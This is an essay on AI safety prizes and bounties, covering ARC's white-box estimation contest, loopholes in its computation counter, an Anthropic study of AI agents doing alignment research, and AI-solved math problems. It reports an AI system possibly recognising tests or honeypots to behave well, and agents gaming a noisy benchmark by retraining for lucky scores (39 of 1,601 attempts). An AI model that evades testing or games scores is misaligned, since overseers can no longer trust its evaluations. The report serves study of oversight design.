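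The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is black-box sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. White-box estimation predicts the average from the network's weights instead of relying only on samples. The contest allowed both approaches and any mixture of them.

### Why an average matters for safety

The Alignment Research Center is interested in behaviour that is too rare to observe in testing. If an AI system does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, but a system that handles a billion requests a day would do it about once a day. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Center asks whether a system would undermine human control in any unusual situations, and warns that a highly intelligent one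 may not fall for "honey pots", or staged temptations.

Suppose a second AI system, a "catastrophe detector", labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average label is then the probability of catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scheme in which developers look for the kinds of input that raise this average, while training the model to lower it. Developers who rely on samples will estimate the average as zero until one of the samples contains a catastrophe. An estimator that works from the model's weights might give a small positive number, which developers could then reduce by further training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes this as the last stage of the Center's hoped-for method of aligning a powerful AI system.

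The Alignment Research Center's earlier work on the presumption of independence gave it no obvious numerical score for ranking entries. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal, to beat random sampling at predicting what neural networks do. Anyone can test whether a method does this by comparing its errors with those of a random-sampling program that uses the same amount of computing. The Center described its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", but now thought it could make progress on some core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics".

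### A network small enough to solve by hand

The contest uses multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, a first layer with two neurons, A = max(x, 0) and B = max(y, 0), and an output C = max(A − B, 0). A sampler repeatedly draws x and y at random, calculates C, and averages the results. C has a standard deviation of about 0.51, so the typical error of the average is about 0.05 after 100 runs and about 0.005 after 10,000.

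A simple white-box estimator follows the averages and variances through the network instead:

1. The positive part of a standard bell curve has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. These are the exact figures for A and B.
2. A − B therefore has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682, or a standard deviation of 0.826.
3. If A − B also followed a bell curve, the average of its positive part would be 0.826 × 0.399, or 0.329.

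The true average of C is 0.282, so this short calculation is about as accurate as 120 runs. Its error comes from the third step, which assumes that A − B follows a bell curve, when in fact A − B is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, whenever x and y are both negative. The approximation is better in wide networks, where each neuron adds up hundreds of small terms, but errors accumulate in deep ones because each layer starts from slightly wrong figures for the layer before. Unlike sampling, this estimator can't be made more accurate by running it for longer.

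The Center's own method also tracks higher cumulants, numbers that describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the method with sampling. For a network of fixed depth and n neurons wide, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, while the Center's best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

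The advantage was larger for rare events. Using roughly as much computation as N samples, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. If N is a million, that is a one-in-100-million event, which a million samples would have a 1 percent chance of including. The method failed in deeper networks, but the Center was very confident it could be improved.

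### Three rounds

AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, hosted the challenge. The first prize round offered $50,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), and the second, which closed on 17 October, offered another $100,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). The total was 30 times what the Center had offered for its two matrix problems in 2023.

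| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 2026 | 28 May | 18 June | August |
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the best scores | None | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

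In each round, the computing budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The reference figures took around 15,000 times as much computing. A contestant, jamesrahenry, described the task in *predicting a network without running* as guessing the average output "if you did run it a billion times".

The grader multiplies the mean squared error over the last layer's neurons by the share of the budget used, which counts as no less than a set minimum. It then averages the result over many networks, and the lowest score wins. A contestant who only samples gains nothing by using more of the budget, or by using less. Halving the number of samples halves the share of the budget used but doubles the squared error, so the score stays the same until the share reaches the minimum, and lowering it requires a better method than sampling.

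A program could also score well by memorising the networks on the public leaderboard. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private test network but different amounts on the public ones, a pattern very unlikely to occur by chance. The organisers replied that the leaderboard would not decide any prizes. Each team could choose up to two entries, which the organisers would rerun on newly generated networks.

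The organizers first planned to announce results on 1 October, but then extended Phase 2 by four weeks. A contestant's forum post gives 15 November as the new date for naming the winners. As of 12 November, the Alignment Research Center had published nothing about the results on its blog. The fullest account of what contestants tried is still the one they wrote themselves after Phase 1.

### What scored well in Phase 1

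When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The Center had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. It may still be right, since contestants may not have found the best possible algorithms in a couple of months. But variants of the Center's own method, which had led the eight-layer warm-up, fell behind when the network became four times deeper.

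*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant put together with the help of a language model, covers the forum's 53 discussions up to 13 August and more than a dozen later write-ups. The table shows some of the public scores it reports, in ten-millionths:

| Phase 1 entry | Score (lower is better) | Method published? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, for comparison | 6.5 | Yes |
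| Team Puffi's main entry, based on evenly spread inputs | 0.91 | Yes |
| The leader after a rescore in August | 0.18 | No |
| Two entries removed in the rescore | 0.015 and 0.001 | No |
| Team Puffi's other entry, which doesn't sample | 16.5 | Yes |

Many of the best-documented entries used the fact that doubling the input to the contest's networks doubles the output. A contestant can therefore account for the input's length exactly and average only over its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, spread as evenly as possible. In Team Puffi's comparison, ordinary random inputs gave nearly three times the squared error of this set. Teams also saved computation by leaving out neurons that almost never produced any output.

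These are good ideas, but they bring the Center little closer to its goal. An evenly spread set of 66,048 inputs is about as unlikely as a random set to include one that causes a one-in-a-billion disaster. The contest scored estimates of average outputs because the Center hoped that methods for predicting averages would also predict rare events, but sampling can estimate an average without predicting rare events.

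Team Puffi's second entry was closer to what the Center wanted. It used algebra from cosmology to extend the Center's method with a compressed description of the fourth cumulants. The entry had 77 percent less error in the last layer than the version that stops at third cumulants, but it still scored 18 times worse than the team's sampler.

The organisers responded by making the Phase 2 network wider and shallower, to give methods like this a better chance. One contestant's measurements suggest that the change helped. With equal computation, a simple white-box estimator and ordinary sampling were about level on networks the size of those in Phase 1. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the white-box estimator stayed ahead of sampling up to at least 48 layers. However, the sampler in the Phase 1 comparison had only 512 runs, while the contest budget allowed 65,000.

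Some contestants combined the approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up from the first weeks of Phase 2, averages a white-box estimate and a sampling estimate, with weights of three-quarters and one-quarter. The average can be more accurate than either estimate because their errors have different causes and partly cancel. If the errors are unrelated and sampling has three times the squared error of the white-box method, these weights are the best choice and give a squared error 25 percent lower than the white-box method's. The write-up reports a 24.85 percent improvement on its baseline.

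The Center ran the contest in rounds, so it could see what its problem rewarded and change the problem before offering most of the money. The sponsor of an ordinary bounty can't do this. The Center still had to judge which network width and depth would encourage the methods it wanted.

### A counter that contestants could fool

The scores are valid only if the grader counts computation correctly. AIcrowd built flopscope, a tool that counts the arithmetic operations a program performs. The Alignment Research Center warned from the start that the tool was "definitely hackable", for instance by a program that altered the count held in memory. The center made contestants responsible for avoiding such tricks, even in code written by a language model.

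Contestants reported two problems. The tool that measured computation counted the multiplications in one kind of large calculation but not the additions, so anyone who used that calculation got about twice the intended budget. The contestant who disclosed this said that their best public score depended on the error, and did not select that entry for the final evaluation. Another team reported that a language model had fitted a program to the public test networks, and that a second language model had detected this.

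The top two entries on the leaderboard had errors far smaller than any published method could explain. They disappeared in the August rescore without a public explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes the leading scores as "removed, not explained". One of the entrants reappeared lower down with an ordinary score.

In Phase 1, contestants could do calculations outside flopscope, and the grader counted the time this took against them. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned such calculations, along with compiled code and most other ways of avoiding flopscope's count. Automated checks ran on every entry. An AI agent could help examine anything suspicious, and a person reviewed whatever remained unresolved. Contestants had meanwhile reported more counting errors, so the organisers planned to correct the tool and regrade the affected entries before teams made their final selections.

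This is a lot of work for a contest with automatic scoring, though it is easier to delegate than judging the ELK prize. Deciding whether a program avoided the counter requires a good software engineer, who doesn't need a view about which ideas will matter for alignment. But a flaw in a counter can do more harm than an occasional lapse by a human judge, because anyone who finds it can use it on every network.

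### Paying for ideas as well as scores

An entry can score well without adding to anyone's understanding, so the Alignment Research Center set aside $30,000 of the $150,000 for algorithmic contributions. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) says that the Center will award this money at its own discretion, to the method that most improves its understanding of white-box estimation for random networks. The Center prefers "mechanistic" methods, which work from the structure of the network, and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. The judges would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas had improved performance the most.

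The Center could hardly have automated this decision, because nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had hoped that a stricter performance test might replace a definition, but an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture behind it. They also noted that sampling with evenly spread inputs often beats random sampling on the stricter test, even though it isn't mechanistic.

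If the final Phase 1 ranking resembles the public one, most of that round's money will go to entries using the kind of method the Center said interested it less. Reserving a larger share of the prize money for contributions would have avoided this, but contestants would have depended more on the judges' opinion. The score prizes still gave the Center a strong sampler to compare its own methods against.

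The guidelines encourage contestants to use language models but ask them to say how much they did so and to label explanations they haven't checked. One Phase 1 write-up, which lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, shows why this is useful, because it reports a flaw that readers could not have seen from the score alone. After about 90 experiments on the learned component that was the entry's central idea, the contestant found that deleting it changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure, although it accounted for 61 percent of the computation.

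### Secrecy

Contestants competing for the best score have good reason to keep successful methods secret. One contestant reviewed 1,405 graded Phase 1 entries and found that 864 had scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. From this, *A technique census of Phase 1* concluded that score prizes reward contestants for keeping their methods to themselves, while contribution prizes reward them for publishing.

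The figures probably overstate how many people were keeping secrets, because a team could submit up to 50 entries a day in Phase 1. Some contestants were also only waiting to publish. Fourteen more write-ups and companion pieces appeared between 14 and 18 August, around the deadline for the contribution prize, when rivals could no longer use them in Phase 1. But several earlier write-ups left out parts of the method or the contestant's rank, and the leader after the rescore had published nothing.

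The contribution prize did not require contestants to publish, either. They could email a write-up to the organisers, and at least one sent a fuller version than the one on the forum. Smaller "community contribution" prizes, typically $500 to $5,000, gave people a more direct reason to post publicly.

According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, prizewinners had to release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the money to the next team. The rule is sensible, but it applies to only a handful of entries and takes effect after the competition for that prize is over. A strong team in Phase 1 could also expect to compete for twice as much money in Phase 2, which gave it more reason not to publish early.

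Secrecy led to duplicated effort, as Wright's analysis of prizes would predict. At least four teams separately built the same set of 66,048 directions. Publication, by contrast, let another contestant build on Team SOX's work. Team SOX had described a low-compute method for sorting neurons into those that are almost always off, those that are almost always on and those that need sampling. The other contestant combined this method with evenly spread directions and got a score about 20 percent better than Team SOX's.

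Kellen Heraty, whose entry was among the best documented, proved a result that the contest's scoring could not reward. In an idealised, infinitely wide version of the Phase 1 network, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions without negative weights can have an error more than about 0.023 percent below that of the set the teams were already using. Readers of the proof therefore need not look for a better set of that kind. The proof also gives a clue to the leader's method, since the leading entry's squared error was about a fifth of what the documented sets achieved. According to the survey, the leader may be choosing weights to suit each network, possibly including negative ones. Other contestants had calculated that ideal weights of this sort would help a great deal, but had found no way to compute them without already knowing the answer.

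### From random networks to trained ones

All the networks in the contest are untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center calls this choice a bet that methods for such networks will carry over to trained ones, by adapting the estimate at each step of training. Hilton compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and a step of training as the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder. Winer describes how that step might work. Researchers would monitor training, detect new structure as it formed in the model, and turn it into advice for the estimator.

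One argument for the bet is that every network starts out random, and training adds structure without removing all of that randomness. Researchers studying how trained networks work often explain part of a behaviour and must leave the rest as noise. If they could account for the noise, they would have a better chance of noticing what training had added. The argument against the bet is that estimates for trained networks may have a different kind of error. Many small influences tend to average out in a random network, but a few neurons in a trained network may respond together to something specific. An estimator that treats those neurons as nearly unrelated could miss the rare behaviour it was meant to find.

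The leading Phase 1 methods look especially hard to transfer. Doubling the input no longer doubles the output if each neuron adds a constant, as neurons in many networks do, and the inputs that might trigger dangerous behaviour are not symmetrical random noise. A little evidence supports the Center. Hilton reports that researchers trained a small network to imitate another by using white-box estimates of the difference between them. The method worked, but no better than ordinary training.

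A contest on trained networks would test the assumption more directly, and some contestants said they would find it more motivating. It would be harder to design, because contestants who knew how the organisers had trained the networks could use a lot of computing beforehand to fit a predictor to thousands of similar examples. Such a predictor might beat every mechanistic method without helping anyone understand a new network. With random networks, the Center can at least find out cheaply whether its approach fails at the first step, in which case it could give up before paying for a contest on trained networks.

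## Bounties when AI systems can solve the problem

On 4 December 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported that an AI system had disproved one of its conjectures. The conjecture belonged to the same research program as the estimation contest and was precise enough for a bounty, but the Center got its answer by working directly with OpenAI.

### A conjecture about beating random sampling

The Center believes that for any computation on random input, some "mechanistic" estimator, which works from the computation's structure, can predict the average output at least as well as random sampling. Neyman and colleagues illustrate the advantage of knowing the structure with a catastrophe detector that raises an alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Seeing a single alarm would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but someone who knows the structure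 can estimate each condition's probability from about a million samples and multiply the three to get one in 10¹⁸.

The disproved conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling on cumulative squared error. Roughly, this is the estimator's squared error after one unit of computing, plus its squared error after two units, and so on without end. A sampler's squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so its total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. This sum grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million samples and 28 after a trillion. A mechanistic estimator was supposed to keep the total finite, which only requires its squared error to shrink slightly faster than 1/n.

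The speedup itself would hardly matter in practice. The Center wanted to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with an exact test, so that it could ask AI systems for any estimator with a finite total.

Hilton and colleagues had found such estimators for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula. They had worked on the topic for about six months and were about to release their paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. They verified it in Lean and studied it until they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the wording. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator looks up information. Refuting the main version may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard to compute, but Hilton and colleagues think that version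 is very likely false too. The counterexample doesn't refute the weaker belief that mechanistic estimators can at least match sampling.

The conjecture had taken about a person-year of work. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. But the work did produce the positive results, and it left the Center with people who could tell whether the counterexample was a trick.

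A bounty posted six months earlier might have had the same result, but only if somebody with a strong enough model had entered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could readily reproduce a counterexample from a one-paragraph summary, but reproducing one this way is much easier than finding it.

The Center published the AI-generated summary of the counterexample instead of writing it up properly, because the counterexample mostly closes this line of research. A summary may be enough for a sponsor who only needs to know whether to stop, but a sponsor who wants to build on a theorem will usually need to understand its proof.

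### Ten problems with a score

AI systems can also do some experimental alignment research if someone has found a way to score it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study for Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, caving to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour, so the tasks were much like scored contests.

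Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each task for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again. The agents shared their results on a forum. The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitor blocked methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model.

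Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop ideas. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and since the scores were noisy, the best one was partly luck. Anthropic's most striking result is that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent, but the figure for people is the average across their ideas. The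 agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

The agents' lower cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the hardware for training. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The important human contribution was the choice of benchmarks. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Even with the fuller set of tests, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten tasks, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably catch a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A funder who had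 offered bounties for these scores would have had to accept the drop in instruction following.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they trained the same model again to get a higher score by chance. One such attempt reached the top three for its task, so a sponsor who uses a noisy score should limit the number of entries or retest the winners on new data.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a problem that is hard to supervise. There was another reason for caution in an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which AI agents worked on using weak models to train stronger ones. The Decoder reports that the agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the possible improvement on new mathematics tasks but only 47 percent on new coding tasks. Anthropic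 acknowledged that the original problem was unusually suitable for automation because it had a single objective measure of success.

### More papers than readers

Without an automatic score, someone has to read the plausible answers that AI systems can produce. The clearest evidence of the strain comes from arXiv, the online repository where most mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

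From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its procedures. Avasthi (2026) objected that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. Her complaint supports the view that checking has become the bottleneck, although she thinks a cap is the wrong response.

Reviewers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are the kind of people a sponsor would ask to check an answer to the Center's matrix problems. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that authors can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027 it limited each author to five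 papers, but its public list still has 1,665. The program committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to read even if every paper had only one reader. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

STOC now tells reviewers who the authors are, publishes every submission, and lets authors and reviewers use language models if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which a human author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

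A bounty is meant to let its sponsor judge a solution without judging the solver. STOC's committee has so many submissions to review that it has started judging the people who submitted them too. A conference needs speakers who can answer questions, which gives it a reason to do this that a bounty sponsor lacks, since a proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it. But a sponsor with hundreds of entries and one qualified reader would be tempted to judge the solvers as well.

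When plausible wrong answers are cheaper to write, a judge can accept a much smaller share of them before submitting them becomes profitable. In the earlier worked example, where a wrong answer cost $1,000 to write, the judge of a $160,000 prize could safely accept about 0.6 percent of them. If an agent can write one in an hour for $4, the limit falls to one in 40,000. For a $500 bounty at the same $4 cost, the limit is one in 125, which a careful person might manage.

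Lean largely solves this problem for theorems. If the sponsor publishes an exact statement in Lean and accepts only Lean proofs, a thousand wrong entries use some computing time, but nobody has to read them. However, someone has to write all the definitions in Lean first. That was possible for natural latents, but the ELK contest depended on concepts that the Center could explain only through examples. Lean also can't check whether the statement is the one the sponsor should have written.

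### A million-dollar problem, solved as written

That limitation became important in 2026 for the Millennium Prizes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute established in 2000 by offering $1 million for each of seven problems. One problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the solution using a model that the public cannot access. Checking the solution in Lean took another 17 hours, according to TVP World.

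In OpenAI's solution, a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but Scientific American reports that many experts had imagined the problem without one. It also reports that it is unclear whether the method could work without the force. So some may say that OpenAI used a loophole. A Lean proof can't settle that argument, because both sides can agree that the proof is correct.

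The institute had chosen a classic problem and published an official description of it, and mathematicians had 26 years to notice the gap between the wording and the intended problem. The sponsor of a new alignment conjecture can rely on much less scrutiny. AI systems make such gaps riskier, because they can search for an answer that satisfies the exact wording long before people have finished discussing what the wording should be.

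### How the Clay Mathematics Institute handles AI proofs

The Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* do not mention AI. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed one, and then survive at least two years of scrutiny. The institute must also decide that mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution before it considers appointing a committee to examine it in detail.

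On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted, formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He posted the proof on his personal website in a formal language instead of writing a conventional paper (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026).

Two weeks later, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous. It acknowledged that its rules predate modern proof checking but stood by their principles of correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Even if a journal published the proof immediately, the two-year wait would rule out payment before December 2028.

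This policy is reasonable for a sponsor that wants people to learn new mathematics, but it would have been a bad one for the Alignment Research Center, which needed to know quickly whether to abandon a conjecture. A small sponsor also could not check solutions the way the institute does. The institute refuses direct submissions and relies on journals and the rest of the profession to find serious solutions, because a plausible solution to a famous problem will be "effectively unmissable". Most mathematicians have never heard of natural latents, so the sponsors of that bounty could not have relied on the profession to check an answer.

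Two of the institute's rules would be easier to borrow. The first allows a small award, from separate funds, for a counterexample that shows only that a problem needs rewording. (It doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, where either answer counts as a solution.) A similar rule would let a sponsor reward someone for finding a mistake in a conjecture without spending the whole bounty. The second lets the institute share a prize with people whose earlier published insights were crucial to the solution.

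Sharing credit may be harder when the solver is an AI system. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI would not tell him whether it had trained the model on user data, which might have included his and Alpöge's private prompts. Bounty entrants who worry that a model's owner could learn from their unfinished work have another reason to keep it secret.

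### Cheap bounties or no bounties

AI systems could make bounties far cheaper. In the worked example with ten researchers, an attempt cost $50,000, and a prize had to be at least $156,250 to attract both strong researchers. Suppose a search like the one in Chen and colleagues' study, costing about $1,000, had the same 40 percent chance of success. A prize of $3,125 would then be enough to attract two competitors, and the sponsor could post 50 lemmas for $156,250. If the lemmas were stated in Lean, the sponsor could pay each winner the same day.

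But if the competitors can rent a suitable model for $1,000, so can the sponsor. Wright's case for prizes depends on researchers knowing more than the funder, and a competitor who rents the same model may know no more than the sponsor. The two competitors are also likely to fail on the same problems, so the second adds less than a second independent researcher would. The sponsor might as well run the model itself and avoid writing terms and handling entries.

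A bounty is still useful when solvers differ in ways that the sponsor can't see. Angell, for example, had recently developed the method that the matrix problem needed. Solvers also differ in their access to better models, but money may not attract the companies that have them. OpenAI said it did not intend to seek the $1 million for Navier–Stokes. Famous problems attract these companies without a prize, but a sponsor may need a personal connection to interest them in an obscure conjecture about estimators. Most sponsors don't have the kind of connection that the Alignment Research Center had.

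The Center's response to the counterexample fits the view that solving formal problems is no longer the scarce skill. It has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems. Before OpenAI's model could disprove anything, someone still had to think of cumulative squared error and see why a finite total would be useful.

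AI systems can also help with part of that work. Readers found the mistakes in the Center's matrix problem and Kosoy's conjecture only after publication, and a sponsor could now ask a model to look for such errors before posting a bounty. A model can also look for a trivial proof that the sponsor didn't intend. These checks would catch many badly worded problems, but they wouldn't show whether a problem is relevant to safety. A funder could offer a prize for good problems instead of good answers, though it would then need a panel to decide which problems were worth solving.

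## Proposals for prizes worth millions, 2022 to 2026

In the autumn of 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities looked into whether to help set up an organisation to run an alignment contest, which would pay tens of millions of dollars or more for solving important open questions. Its researcher spent about 16 hours on this and was mildly excited about the contest, as long as somebody ran it especially well. Money seemed to be available, and Holden Karnofsky had floated a figure of about $1 billion, but nobody had a question worth that much.

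The researcher tried to estimate how much work such a contest would attract. By a rough count, people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000. The Millennium Prizes had attracted perhaps 7 million hours in about 20 years, a figure obtained by multiplying someone else's guess for one of the problems by seven.

| Success of the alignment contest | Hours of research | Cost per hour of a $1 billion prize | Cost per hour of a $100 million prize |
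|---|---|---|---|
| Middling: a fortieth of the Millennium Prizes' hours | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Exceptional: a quarter of their hours | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 |

The researcher later acknowledged that the comparison is shaky. The Millennium Prizes are worth $7 million in total, or about $1 per estimated hour, so mathematicians can't have been working mainly for the money. They were working on famous problems that their colleagues respected, and an alignment prize would have to build that prestige from very little. The researcher also doubted that $1 billion would attract many more entries than $100 million.

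Rethink Priorities wanted any prize question to pass three tests before the prize was launched. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, the intended entrants should like it, and someone highly sceptical of such prizes should have tried to find flaws in it. Logical uncertainty would have failed the first test, since most of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial. Mark Xu, who had run the ELK contest with Christiano, warned that entrants needed a clearer standard than the approval of five alignment researchers. The proposal therefore favoured problems close to engineering and advised against "an enormous philosophy/theory prize", advice that rules out most of alignment theory.

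### What would count as solving alignment

Forum users had also been looking for a suitable question. In *If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment*, one user replied that the prize should be for defining the alignment problem clearly, and another thought that doing so would get the field about 90 percent of the way. A third pointed to a question Karnofsky had listed, about what alignment result or product would justify a $1 billion prize. Karnofsky expected that scoping, promoting, guiding and judging a prize would take a lot of work, and was most excited about offering one after the hard thinking about what to reward had been done.

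Another, more modest proposal was to offer $1 million to $10 million for concrete steps achievable soon. Sponsors would learn from each prize before offering the next. This is a sensible way to test whether a question is good, but the sponsor still has to know which steps lead towards alignment.

A prize for solving all of alignment is hard to judge because nobody can test a proposal on an AI system that doesn't exist yet. In a 2022 discussion, *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, one commenter expected a thousand researchers to come up with reasons they had solved alignment, without understanding what was supposed to be hard. Another imagined the argument that would follow. The entrant says the judge can't prove the proposal will fail, and the judge says the entrant can't prove it will work. When the judge asks for more detail, the entrant replies that nobody can supply it until the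 AI system exists.

Some people had suggested paying only if Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both accepted the solution. They had disagreed for years about iterated amplification, so an argument that fooled one of them might not fool the other. Suppose each would accept 2 percent of plausible wrong answers, like the judge in the earlier example, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would accept only one wrong answer in 2,500. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 to write, the sponsor could safely offer up to $2.5 million, compared with $50,000 with a single judge. A $1 billion prize would require an error rate below one in a million.

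Requiring two judges to approve an answer also means rejecting more good ones. If each independently recognises a correct solution 70 percent of the time, both do so 49 percent of the time. The commenter who described the idea thought it was better than nothing, but that it would not look fair enough to a thousand researchers. An outsider would have to convince two people who could not settle their own disagreement, without knowing what either would accept.

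A narrower problem is easier to judge, but people may disagree about whether solving it matters. Benchmarks have the same weakness. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. It includes many questions chosen because GPT-3 had got them wrong, so a different model that was just as untruthful would probably score better. An entrant could also train a model on the answers. Either model could win a prize for a high score without making AI more honest in general.

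### Delaney's case for paying later

Oscar Delaney wrote *AI safety prizes* in July 2026 with a new wave of donors from the AI industry in mind. Delaney argues that prizes let funders pay only for work that has proved valuable. Like Wright, Delaney thinks prizes are most useful when applicants know things about their own chances that they can't easily demonstrate. A good prize also needs a solution that is easy to check, and enough publicity to make winning worth more than the cash.

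Delaney adds that a donor can keep the money invested until someone wins. If the investment doubles, the donor can pay for twice as much research. A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everybody can double their money in a year, a researcher values $2 million next year no more than $1 million now. Some donors probably have better investments than a theorist with no savings, but that theorist is also the least able to wait for payment.

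Delaney recommends keeping the prize money in a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy, a precaution that would have helped entrants to the Future Fund's contest. Investments can also lose value, so a fund that holds mostly AI shares in the hope of doubling its money offers entrants less security than one that holds cash.

Delaney also hopes that advanced AI will help judge the entries, so that funders need less expert time than grant applications now take. AI could plausibly help find errors in proofs. But AI that can help judge alignment proposals may arrive at about the same time as the systems that need aligning, and entrants would have to guess what judges with much better tools will think of their work.

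These arguments didn't persuade Delaney that a detailed technical prize for alignment was possible. One alternative was a grand prize, perhaps worth billions, awarded if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had solved alignment. But Delaney expected progress to come in many small improvements, which a single prize at the end would reward badly. Annual prizes for the best papers would fit better, though the judging would be subjective and might not be a good use of experts' time.

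Delaney was most optimistic about hardware for verifying how people use computing power. For instance, a device might confirm that a data center is only running existing AI models, not training new ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides trust to analyze the evidence without revealing secrets.

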